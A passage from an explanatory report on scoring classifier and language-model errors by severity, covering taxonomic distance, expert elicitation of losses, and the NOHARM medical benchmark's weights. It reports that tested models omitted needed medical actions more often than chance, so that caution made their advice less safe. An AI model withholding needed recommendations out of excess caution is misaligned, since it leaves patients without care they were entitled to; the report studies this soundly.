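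In the iNaturalist table, for example, soft labels with β = 10 cut the mean distance over mistakes from 2.43 to 2.10, an apparent improvement of 14%. But for every 1,000 photographs, the number of mistakes rose from 440 to 555 and their total distance from about 1,070 to about 1,160. Even if the tree's distances measure severity exactly, this model is 8% worse than the ordinary one. Some of the more distant mistakes did disappear or move closer, because each of the 115 extra mistakes adds at least 1 to the total, which rose by less than 115. When Karthik and colleagues plotted the mistakes at each height, they found that lowering β mostly added mild mistakes and left the number of severe ones about the same.

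Soft labels with β = 30 lowered the mean over all cases from 1.07 to 1.03 without raising the error rate, so the objection seems not to apply to them, but this gain disappeared with a better baseline. Karthik and colleagues repeated the experiment without shrinking the images beforehand, which made all the networks more accurate. The mean over all cases was then 0.96 with ordinary training and 0.98 with soft labels at β = 30.

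They also found that soft labels damage calibration. On the ImageNet classes, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.6 percentage points after ordinary training and 59 points after training with soft labels at β = 5. A standard correction reduced the soft-label gap only to 11 points. An overseer who later gets actual severity ratings from a specialist needs calibrated probabilities to apply them, so training on soft labels based on the tree can make it harder to replace tree distance with a better measure.

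### Taxonomic scores for vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary text. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of their taxonomic mistakes. Rayeed and colleagues showed 100,000 pictures of organisms to 18 models with downloadable weights and asked for each organism's name at several ranks, from phylum down to species. On average, the models got the phylum right 72.5% of the time and the scientific name 12.3% of the time. The researchers measure a mistake's severity by counting the ranks from the correct answer up to the ancestor it shares with the model's answer, and they average this count over mistakes only.

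That average can make a much less accurate model look better. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model they ran for comparison, named the right phylum 98.5% of the time and had a severity of 1.00 on the rest. Llama-3.2-Vision was wrong 45% of the time but had a severity of 0.16. Distances are whole numbers, so at least 84% of the Llama mistakes that went into the average had a distance of zero. This happens when an answer names something inside the right phylum, such as "birds" for the phylum that contains them. Multiplying severity by error rate ranks the two models more sensibly, at roughly 0.015 for BioCLIP-2 and 0.07 for Llama. Rayeed and colleagues advise against using severity alone to rank models, and suggest comparing it only between models of similar accuracy or between taxonomic ranks within one model.

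The same thing happens when all ranks are combined. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the lowest severity of the 18 models, at 2.22, but answered only 35.0% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-30B had a severity of 2.47 and answered 50.3% correctly. Averaged over all questions, including those answered correctly, that is about 1.44 ranks per question for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.23 for Qwen3-VL-30B, assuming that the answers nobody could place on the tree were no worse than the others. An answer like "a small brown bird" corresponds to no point on the tree, so it counts as wrong but is left out of the severity average. Between 2.5% and 23.3% of a model's answers were left out this way, with the largest shares among the least accurate models.

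Rayeed and colleagues also calculated a similarity score over all answers, based on how deep in the tree the common ancestor lies. Ranking the models by this score had a correlation of 0.959 with ranking them by accuracy. More than a decade after ImageNet's organizers gave up on hierarchical error, averaging over all cases still adds little to what an overseer can learn from the error rate about which model is better.

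Hierarchical precision and recall can change the ranking more, because they account for how specific an answer is. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared eight vision-language models, now several generations old, on 6,000 photographs of species. LLaVA came last by exact match but had high precision and low recall, so its answers were often vague but seldom false. GPT-4 led on most measures but came behind QVLChat on precision, because it gave more specific answers that were wrong. The difference between vague and false answers resembles the one between errors of omission and commission. Which is worse still depends on the user. Someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom gets no help from the answer "it's a mushroom", even though that answer has perfect precision.

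Scores for free text also depend on where each answer is placed on the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers by hand and tested automatic methods against those placements. The best method chose the same point 47.1% of the time, though its wrong placements were usually close.

### Why the tree never overrules a confident answer

Karthik and colleagues also used heights as the penalties in conditional risk minimization, which gives the answer with the lowest expected penalty. This can change the answer when the model's probabilities are spread over several classes. Suppose the model assigns a picture probabilities of 0.4 for "skyscraper", 0.3 for "sheepdog" and 0.3 for "poodle". "Skyscraper" is the most probable answer, but its expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The expected penalty for "sheepdog" is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5, so the rule picks "sheepdog" over "skyscraper".

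But they prove that the rule never changes an answer that has a probability above one half, whatever the shape of the tree. Let i be that answer and p its probability. Let j be any other answer, and h the height at which i and j meet. If the truth is i, answering j costs h more than answering i. If the truth is some third class outside the branch where i and j meet, it is equally far from both, and the choice makes no difference. If the truth is inside that branch, it is at most h away from i, so answering j saves at most h. Therefore

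expected cost of j − expected cost of i ≥ hp − h(1 − p) = h(2p − 1)

and the right-hand side is positive whenever p is above one half.

In their experiments, the networks were often more than 50% confident, so the rule changed few first answers and reduced the mean distance over all cases only slightly. It greatly improved the order of the remaining answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. It even gave the best top-k distances on a tree with shuffled classes, because it applies the tree only after training.

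The theorem is a problem for an overseer worried about rare disasters. With tree-based costs, a model that thinks a mushroom is 51% likely to be a certain edible species must name that species, even if the other 49% is on a deadly one. Changing the branch lengths does not help, whether they are learned, as Karthik and colleagues suggest, or assigned by experts, as Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest. The proof also holds for unequal lengths, since switching the answer from i to j can never save more than the distance between them.

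### Close relatives can have different consequences

The genus *Amanita* contains both the death cap, which can kill, and Caesar's mushroom, which people eat. The costs of confusing them, and of confusing the death cap with another deadly species, look like this:

| True species | Model's answer | Smallest shared group | Tree distance | FungiCLEF poison cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | Caesar's mushroom | Genus *Amanita* | 1 | 100 |
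| Caesar's mushroom | Death cap | Genus *Amanita* | 1 | 1 |
| Death cap | Deadly webcap | Order Agaricales | 3 | 0 |

The first mistake could kill someone, but it gets the smallest penalty the tree allows for a wrong answer. The third gets three times that penalty, but a forager who believes it will correctly leave the mushroom alone.

Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2021) write in *Danish Fungi 2020* that species in the same genus are the most likely to be confused, and they chose *Amanita* as one of six genera for a deliberately difficult version of their dataset. A score based on the tree therefore penalizes the most common kind of confusion least. This may do little harm in the many genera that contain only edible species, but it is a problem in genera that contain both edible and poisonous ones.

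The first two rows of the table also show a problem that no rearrangement of the tree can solve. The distance between the death cap and Caesar's mushroom is the same in both directions, but the penalties for the two errors differ by a factor of 100. SnakeCLEF has a milder version of this problem. The harmless wolfsnake and the venomous krait belong to different families, so the tree treats confusing them as worse than confusing close relatives, but it can't reflect that mistaking the krait for the wolfsnake is worse than the reverse.

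Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, point out that scores based on path length or on the common ancestor are symmetric, meaning that swapping the true and predicted classes leaves the score unchanged. Two of the scores they propose are not symmetric, because they divide by the best score available for the true class or for the predicted class. However, their method gives every path from the top of the tree to the bottom the same total length, so the best available score is 1 for every class at the bottom, and dividing by it has no effect. Swapping the classes therefore changes these two scores only when at least one of the classes is a broader category, such as a genus.

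They also give an example in which the worse of two mistakes depends on the use. For work on DNA, calling a house cat a dog may be worse than calling it a jaguar. For a wildlife camera run by an animal control service, the opposite is probably true, because a loose jaguar calls for a very different response from a stray dog. They solve this by building a separate tree for each use, with classes grouped by the consequences of confusing them. That may be a good way to record severity judgments, but somebody has to make them first, and the main reason to use an existing tree was to avoid making them.

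Taxonomic distance can misrank even the errors that researchers use to motivate it. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which they say mistaking a person for a tree matters far more than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet groups people and trees under "organism" and puts lampposts under "artifact", so mistaking a person for a tree is the smaller error when measured by the height of the common ancestor.

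### How much worse is one more level?

Even if the tree puts the mistakes in the right order, averaging the heights assumes that each extra level adds the same amount of harm. Adding up ranks has the same problem. Bertinetto and colleagues average the heights, although they remark that height is better understood as a logarithm because the number of classes under a category grows exponentially with its height.

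Other scales are just as defensible, since nothing in the tree shows which is right, and they can rank models differently. In the score that Wu and colleagues designed, each level has half the weight of the level above. On the small tree, the penalties for confusing a sheepdog with a poodle, a jaguar and a skyscraper are then 1/4, 1/2 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 2 to 4, where heights give 1 to 2 to 3. If one model calls ten sheepdogs skyscrapers and another calls 35 sheepdogs poodles, their totals by height are 30 and 35, so the first model is better. Under the halving scale, with a poodle error as the unit, the totals are 40 and 35, so the second is better.

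The number of levels also depends on how finely someone divided the subject. The ordinary network's average mistake was 6.97 levels on the ImageNet classes and 2.43 on iNaturalist, but these figures can't be compared because the trees have different depths. Within a single tree, some branches have more levels than others. *LCA-on-the-Line* describes two remedies: counting the steps down to both classes, or replacing depth with a measure of information based on how many classes lie below a category. When a class has several routes to the top, *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) describes it as reasonable to use the one that makes the mistake look smallest, while Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use the longest. Each convention changes the measured severity of mistakes for reasons unrelated to harm.

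Biologists also revise their taxonomies, which can change a model's score without changing how dangerous any animal is. Rayeed and colleagues note that GBIF, an international biodiversity database, moved the group of snakes and lizards from order to class in 2022 and no longer has a single class for reptiles. When they accepted outdated names as correct, average accuracy on reptiles rose from 32.3% to 42.2%.

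### When the proxy is reasonable

Distance works best as a stand-in for severity when neighboring classes call for the same action. A museum that sorts photographs into drawers by family loses little if it files a beetle under the wrong species in the right family, and more if it files the beetle with the spiders. The same is true of image search, or a survey that reports only how many birds and how many mammals passed a camera. In these cases, mistaking one class for another is not much worse than the reverse, and no single class is dangerous. Distance can also help a developer diagnose errors. Rayeed and colleagues found that when a model got the scientific name wrong, its answer was usually two to four ranks away, so it had typically missed more than the fine detail that separates sister species.

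Comparing tree distances with human judgment is difficult because people can judge either how similar two things are or how much harm confusing them would do. Cao and Teufel (2024), in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, asked people about relations between words and found that path length in WordNet did not reliably predict whether people saw one thing as a kind of another. They did not ask about harm, but a tree that does not match people's intuitions about categories is unlikely to measure severity accurately.

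Rayeed and colleagues had three people check one of their graded scores on 306 questions about the features of birds. The score agreed with the raters about 91% as often as the raters agreed with each other. The check covered similarity in color, pattern and body part, but not the tree of species. The researchers acknowledge that their measure has a flaw. It gives a left wing and a right wing a similarity of 0.883 out of 1 because the two are close together on a bird. If a hospital scored X-ray reports this way, naming the wrong lung would count as a small error, even though such a mistake can be serious.

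Before trusting a taxonomy, an overseer can ask a specialist which small branches contain classes that call for different actions. Picek and colleagues' 1,604 species fall into 566 genera, and marking the genera that mix edible and poisonous species is far less work than filling in a full cost matrix. Tree distances could then stand in for severity in the unmixed genera if the user mainly wants a correct name. For the mixed genera, someone who knows about poisons has to rate how bad a mistake is in each direction.

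## How can experts' losses be elicited?

Someone who knows about poisons will say that eating a death cap is worse than throwing away a good mushroom, but may never have considered how many times worse. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from experts. Researchers often call the number a loss instead of a cost. The overseer doesn't need to know the subject, but does need to ask questions the expert can answer and know what kind of scale the answers are on.

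### Rating errors on an anchored scale

The simplest method is to ask experts for a number between two described endpoints, or anchors. Hospital researchers often rate medication errors from 0, for no effect on the patient, to 10, for death. In the protocol for *Medicines Optimisation Assessment Tool (MOAT)*, panel members score each problem independently and the researchers average the scores. A mean below 3 counts as minor, and one above 7 counts as severe, meaning that death or lasting impairment is likely.

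The raters all have to picture the same case. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a study of newborns in intensive care, researchers told the panel to assume that each error reached the patient and happened only once. Those assumptions keep severity separate from frequency and from the chance that a nurse catches the mistake. The study cites Dean and Barber, who validated the scale and advised using at least four experienced raters.

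Asking experts to rate severity directly is quick and cheap. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation* (Åström, Thet Lwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 308 studies that used the scale to value states of health. The most common criticism it found was that raters never have to give anything up. Without a trade-off, the scores can safely be treated only as ordinal, so they can sort errors into severity tiers but can't be used as losses. The scale's endpoints also varied, running from the worst imaginable health to the best in 38% of the studies and from death to perfect health in 16%, so a score of 50 means different things in different studies. AI benchmarks also use direct rating. For example, physicians used a 1–9 scale in *First, do NOHARM* (2025).

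Anchors are harder to write when errors cause several kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave experts a five-level scale that describes each level by deaths, money and other harms. "Substantial" harm covers up to 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Two experts who agree about an event could therefore put it at different levels if one is thinking of deaths and the other of money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

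### Asking what the expert would trade

The standard gamble, a method from health economics, measures how bad an illness is by the risk of death people would accept for a cure. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) asked people to imagine that they had fallen ill at 50 and had 20 years to live. They could live those years with the illness or take a gamble that would restore full health with probability p and otherwise kill them at once. The interviewer changes p until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 0.95, the illness has a value of 0.95 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The loss is 0.05, so twenty such illnesses are as bad as one death. Repeating the question for other outcomes puts them all on a ratio scale, which is needed to calculate an expected loss.

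This calculation assumes that people weigh gains and losses evenly, and most don't. Someone who especially dislikes losses will demand a safer gamble, which makes the illness look milder than the person really thinks it is. Lipman and colleagues correct for this. If λ is the extra weight on losses and the person treats probabilities at face value, their formula reduces to

value = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

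When p is 0.95 and λ is 2, the value falls from 0.95 to about 0.905. The loss nearly doubles, so about ten and a half illnesses equal one death, instead of twenty. The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life instead of risking death. In an experiment with 99 students, this difference disappeared after Lipman and colleagues corrected for loss aversion, distorted probabilities and the lower value people put on distant years.

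For a model's errors, a more direct question is "how many of these would you accept to avoid one of those?" Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, put a question of this kind to 72 patients and 50 health professionals:

- The standard scan finds 85% of bowel cancers. The enhanced scan finds 95%, which means one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened.
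- The enhanced scan also sends 250 more healthy people for an unnecessary colonoscopy. Which scan do you prefer?
- What if it sends 750 more, or 1,250, or 2,250, and so on up to 4,250?

The largest number of false alarms a person would accept to avoid one missed cancer measures how much worse they consider the miss. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients. The highest number offered was 4,250, so the patients' true median may be higher. If an overseer enters the professionals' ratio in a loss matrix, the model should flag anyone whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 1,251, or about 0.08%.

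An overseer can check a stated trade-off by working out the harms it implies. Boone and colleagues told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one patient in 500. Accepting 1,250 needless colonoscopies to find one more cancer therefore means accepting two or three perforations, and accepting 4,250 means eight or nine. When participants accepted even the highest number, the researchers showed them the harms again, and about a third of those participants then named a limit.

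Some people won't make trade-offs at all, so their answers give no ratio. In Boone and colleagues' cancer scenario, 27 of the patients never named a limit, but only three of the professionals didn't. Refusal is common among the public. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 British adults and found that only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. About two-thirds would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms.

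How a question is asked also affects the answers. In *Influenced from the start*, moving the starting point of a time trade-off from the lowest to the highest value shifted the results by an average of 0.19, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* warns that people may respond to the difference between two numbers instead of their ratio, so a question about 10 patients can give a different ratio from the same question about 100. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* used two versions of its questionnaire, with the tasks in opposite orders, to control for the starting point. An overseer can do the same and use the gap between the two sets of answers to judge roughly how far to trust either.

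### Metric elicitation

An expert who can't say how many times worse one kind of error is than another may still be able to say which of two models is better. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out the ratio from such choices. The expert compares two confusion matrices, which are tables that count a model's right and wrong answers for each true class. If the expert's preferences depend only on a fixed loss for each kind of error, exactly one decision threshold suits the expert best, and finding that threshold reveals the ratio of the losses.

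Suppose a calibrated model gives 3,200 patients probabilities of disease spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of them turn out to be ill. At threshold t the model misses 1,600t² ill patients and raises 1,600(1 − t)² false alarms. A doctor thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but has never put it that way. The doctor sees only the middle two columns of this table:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost to this doctor, in false alarms |
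|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 900 | 100 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 14,400 |

In the first round, the doctor compares each row with the next and prefers the lower threshold every time, so the search discards everything above 0.5. The second round uses thresholds of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. The doctor prefers 0.125 (25 misses and 1,225 false alarms) to both of its neighbors, so the search discards everything above 0.25. Three more rounds narrow the range to between 0.078 and 0.109. A threshold of t corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, so the doctor's ratio lies between about 8 and 12. The midpoint of the threshold range gives a ratio of 9.7, compared with a true value of 9.

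The search took five rounds of four comparisons, 20 in all, and each further halving of the range takes four more. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

They also allow the expert to answer wrongly, but only when two matrices are nearly equal in value. Such near-ties are common towards the end of a search, and mistakes there do little damage. For example, one of the doctor's last choices is between 14 misses with 1,314 false alarms and 19 misses with 1,269. The second option has five more misses and 45 fewer false alarms, which is almost exactly a tie when a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. Misreading a table in the first round is a bigger problem, because the search never returns to the half it has discarded.

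The method is also imprecise about very severe errors, because high loss ratios all correspond to a narrow range of thresholds near zero. If the doctor thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same 20 comparisons would only place the threshold between 0 and 0.031, a range that includes every ratio above 31. An estimate close to 100 would take about 40 comparisons.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried the method on people for the first time. Ten participants compared cancer-diagnosis models using flow charts and bar charts of their confusion matrices. Their choices implied that a missed cancer was 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the participant. Each participant then made 15 more comparisons, and their elicited ratio predicted 73% to 100% of these choices. Ali and colleagues note that they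 had no other method to compare these figures with. A crude rule that missed cancers are much worse than false alarms might have predicted many of the same choices.

All ten participants knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons work better than direct questions. It could also mean that the participants had no settled ratio and the search produced one anyway. The participants were aged 25 to 28 and reported at most some knowledge of healthcare. Several said that descriptions of each error's consequences would have made the choices easier. The study therefore shows that people can use the interface, but not whether a specialist's answers would be stable.

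*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to many classes and to fairness between groups. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs and rewards beyond accuracy. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes a related procedure for models that can answer with a set of classes instead of one.

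### Combining a panel's answers

An overseer who asks several experts will get several estimates. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND research institute in the 1950s, lets panel members learn from each other before anyone combines their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps: each expert privately gives an estimate and written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

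Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds with 272 AI experts, who estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to reach each level of harm within five years. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if current practices continue. The researchers say such figures summarize experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The Delphi method does not test whether the panel is right, and experts who read each other's reasons can converge on a shared mistake.

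Cooke's classical model does test the experts. Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question an expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance:

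| | Below the 5% number | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Expert 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the three experts' ranges are equally narrow, Expert 1 counts about ten times as much as Expert 2, and Expert 3 hardly counts.

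Calleo shows that the score can be unfair when the answers to the seed questions share a cause. If one unusual event moves many of the answers in the same direction, every expert looks badly calibrated. In simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An overseer who draws every seed question from one hospital's records could easily have this problem.

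### What outcome records can and can't settle

Severity questions seldom have known answers, which makes Cooke's method hard to apply to them. Records of what happened to patients sometimes help. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, a panel rated new medication errors together with 15 published ones whose outcomes were known (five minor, five moderate and five severe). The researchers used the published errors to check the ratings, and an overseer could use similar cases to weight the raters. But the outcome of a single case is a noisy measure of severity, because a patient can survive a very dangerous mistake. Seed questions about groups would be better, such as how many of 1,000 patients died after receiving ten times the intended dose.

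An error's expected loss depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it is, and even perfect records give only the likelihoods. Suppose a dosing error kills 2% of patients and puts another 30% in hospital, and an expert considers one death as bad as 1,000 hospital stays. The expected loss per patient is then 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 1, or the equivalent of 20.3 hospital stays. A second expert, who differs only in thinking that the error kills 1%, arrives at 10.3. A third accepts the 2% but considers a death as bad as 100 hospital stays, and arrives at 2.3. Better records could settle the first two experts' disagreement about probabilities, but not the first and third experts' disagreement about values. An overseer who asks only for an overall rating can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Asking for probabilities and values separately lets the overseer test experts' probabilities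 with seed questions and elicit their values with trade-off questions.

Averaging people's values is harder to justify than averaging their estimates of a fact, where there is a true figure to get closer to. The midpoint between the professionals' and patients' answers in Boone and colleagues' study is 2,750 false alarms per missed cancer. But averaging the same two answers as missed cancers per false alarm gives a ratio of about 1,930, and the data give no reason to prefer either average. The spread within a single group can be wider still. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes an American survey of 479 people in which 63% would accept 500 or more false positives for each life saved, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

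When values differ, the overseer can keep a separate set of losses for each group and score the models with each. If the same model scores best with every set, nobody has to settle the disagreement. Otherwise, whoever is accountable for using the model has to decide whose values count. An apparent difference in values can also come from misunderstanding. In Boone and colleagues' study, the non-traders were older and had less education than the people who traded, so some of the gap between patients and professionals may reflect how well they understood the question. The written reasons that experts give in a Delphi process can help distinguish misunderstanding from a real difference in values.

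### Choosing the experts

The person best able to spot an error may not be the one who best knows its consequences. A mycologist can tell a death cap from Caesar's mushroom, but a toxicologist or an emergency doctor knows more about what a death cap does to the person who eats it. A panel drawn from several professions is therefore less likely to overlook a whole type of harm. The panel for the study of intravenous medicines had two consultant physicians, three hospital pharmacists and two nurses, all with at least ten years' experience. An overseer can check such credentials without medical knowledge.

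Credentials don't show whether someone is good at expressing judgments as numbers. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) rates domain experts as the most valid source of judgments but notes that they are scarce, and suggests professional forecasters as a partial substitute. Forecasters may estimate the probabilities of outcomes well, but they have no special authority on how bad those outcomes would be.

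An overseer can test experts in some ways without knowing the subject. Boone and colleagues repeated one question to see whether people gave the same answer twice, and included another in which one scan was clearly better. An expert who fails either test has probably misunderstood the task, though one who passes both may still be wrong. Seed questions with recorded answers are a stronger test, but it takes a fair number of them to separate good experts from lucky ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

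### Elicitation with language models

Language models can make elicitation less work by interviewing the expert. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over what the user might value and picks the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most. The language model phrases the question and interprets free-text answers, while ordinary statistical methods update the distribution. This makes the interview easier to audit than a conversation with a chatbot. The system gave better recommendations than earlier methods after the first few questions, but it was tested on investment choices with simulated users.

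A model can also supply a first guess that the expert's answers then correct. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) applies this approach to people's preferences. One of the models it tested, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large monetary values. On two datasets, starting from that model's guesses worked worse than starting with no information, although the model's successor did not have this problem. A poor first guess is especially risky for severity questions because people's answers drift towards the number they start from.

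Some researchers replace the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi panels of models, each instructed to act as a different kind of specialist. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' estimates of how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that models' estimates of population statistics were useful on familiar topics but weak on specialized health data, which is where an overseer is most likely to need help. Both studies tested estimates of facts, not judgments of severity such as how many hospital stays are as bad as a death.

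Other projects use simulated experts alongside real ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) runs a human Delphi study and a simulated one, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) uses AI to help synthesize material that a small panel of senior experts then interprets. A simulated panel can also help find badly worded questions. When Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels disagreed with human experts about a ransomware attack, the written reasons showed that one question was ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and ran the panel again, which would have been slow and expensive with people. An overseer could test questions this way before taking up real experts' time.

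## How are severity weights set in medical benchmarks?

Researchers have done more to score language models by the severity of their errors in medicine than in any other field. The most detailed attempt is NOHARM, a test of medical advice that researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. According to *First, do NOHARM*, physicians rated the severity of each possible error before anyone scored a model. The physicians did not say how many mild errors are as bad as a severe one, so the researchers had to decide that themselves.

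### Rating every action in advance

NOHARM has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology and dermatology, and the revision adds 1,000 variants of them. Each case began as a real question that a primary care doctor sent to a specialist. The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad ways to handle each case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a certain test or starting a certain drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action, giving 12,747 ratings in total.

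The rating scale runs from 1 to 9 and combines two older tools, a RAND-UCLA method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate and WHO's definitions of harm. A score of 7 to 9 means that an action's benefits outweigh its harms, so a model that leaves it out, such as a urine test for a simple urinary infection, commits an error of omission. A score of 1 to 3 means that the harms outweigh the benefits, so a model that recommends the action, such as an opioid for the pain of that infection, commits an error of commission. Scores of 4 to 6 mark uncertain actions, and neither recommending them nor leaving them out counts as an error. Leaving out an action rated 7 could do mild harm, one rated 8 moderate harm, and one rated 9 severe harm. The same three levels apply to recommending an action rated 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

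Once the ratings exist, an overseer with no medical training could score a new model without judging severity, by checking which of the listed actions the model recommends. However, a dangerous recommendation missing from the list has no rating, so it can't count against the model.

The researchers report that the physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure is weak evidence that the physicians agreed on severity, because ratings count as concordant if they span no more than three points. Three physicians who rate an action 7, 8 and 9 are counted as concordant, even though they disagree about whether omitting it would do mild, moderate or severe harm.

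### Models compared with doing nothing

In the revised version, a model's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers also scored a program that offers every patient reassurance but no tests or treatment. It fails severely in 37% of cases, more often than the worst model.

The comparison with the do-nothing program depends on counting cases with severe errors rather than the errors themselves. In the first version, the two worst models each made about 40 severe errors and the do-nothing program made only 29, but the models' errors fell in fewer cases. Doing nothing is also easy to beat, because these patients' doctors had already decided to ask a specialist. A harder test compared the models with ten internists, who worked on 30 of the cases without AI. On a 100-point safety score, the best model beat the internists by 9.7 points, and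 the internists beat the weakest models by 19.2.

Omissions make up more than 80% of the severe errors in the revised version. Part of that imbalance would arise whatever a model knew, because any short set of recommendations leaves out most of the list. In the first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, compared with 63.9% for a program that picked actions at random. The models therefore omitted more than chance would predict, and caution could make them less safe. Prompting GPT-5 to hold back less improved its safety score, but the same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot.

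The safety score seems to measure something that ordinary tests miss. Across models, it correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, but had no significant correlation with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

### What the weights of 1, 8 and 24 do

An overseer can count the cases with a severe error without any weights. The safety score needs them, because it combines all three severity tiers. The revised version counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. The first version used 1, 5 and 25, with this formula for each case:

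harm = total weight of the errors, or the weight of one severe error if that is smaller

safety = 1 − harm / weight of one severe error

A model's score is its average safety over all cases. Applying the formula with both sets of weights shows how much depends on them:

| Errors in one case | Safety with 1, 5, 25 | Safety with 1, 8, 24 |
|---|---|---|
| One mild | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One moderate | 0.80 | 0.67 |
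| Three moderate | 0.40 | 0 |
| One severe | 0 | 0 |
| Five severe | 0 | 0 |

Between versions, the weight of a severe error hardly changed relative to a mild one, but it fell from five times to three times the weight of a moderate one. Three moderate errors, such as three treatments that would each do some recoverable harm, now count as much as one error that could kill. In the first version, models made 57 to 181 moderate errors and 12 to 40 severe ones over the 100 cases. With the old weights of 5 for moderate and 25 for severe, the two tiers contribute roughly equal amounts to the total before the cap. With the new weights of 8 and 24, moderate errors contribute about one and a half times as much as severe ones.

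The cap is also a judgment about severity, because under it five severe errors score no worse than one. This is reasonable if the first error would already have killed the patient, but less reasonable if each error would injure a different organ.

### Why a stable ranking is not a measure of harm

The researchers, rather than the physicians, chose both sets of weights. For the first version, they tried a grid of whole-number multipliers and checked whether the top five models stayed the same when the weights moved one step in any direction. They chose 5 and 25 from a region where the top five changed little. For the revision, they chose the lowest weights at which a rank correlation, tau, reached 0.95. A tau of 0.95 means that two rankings put about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order.

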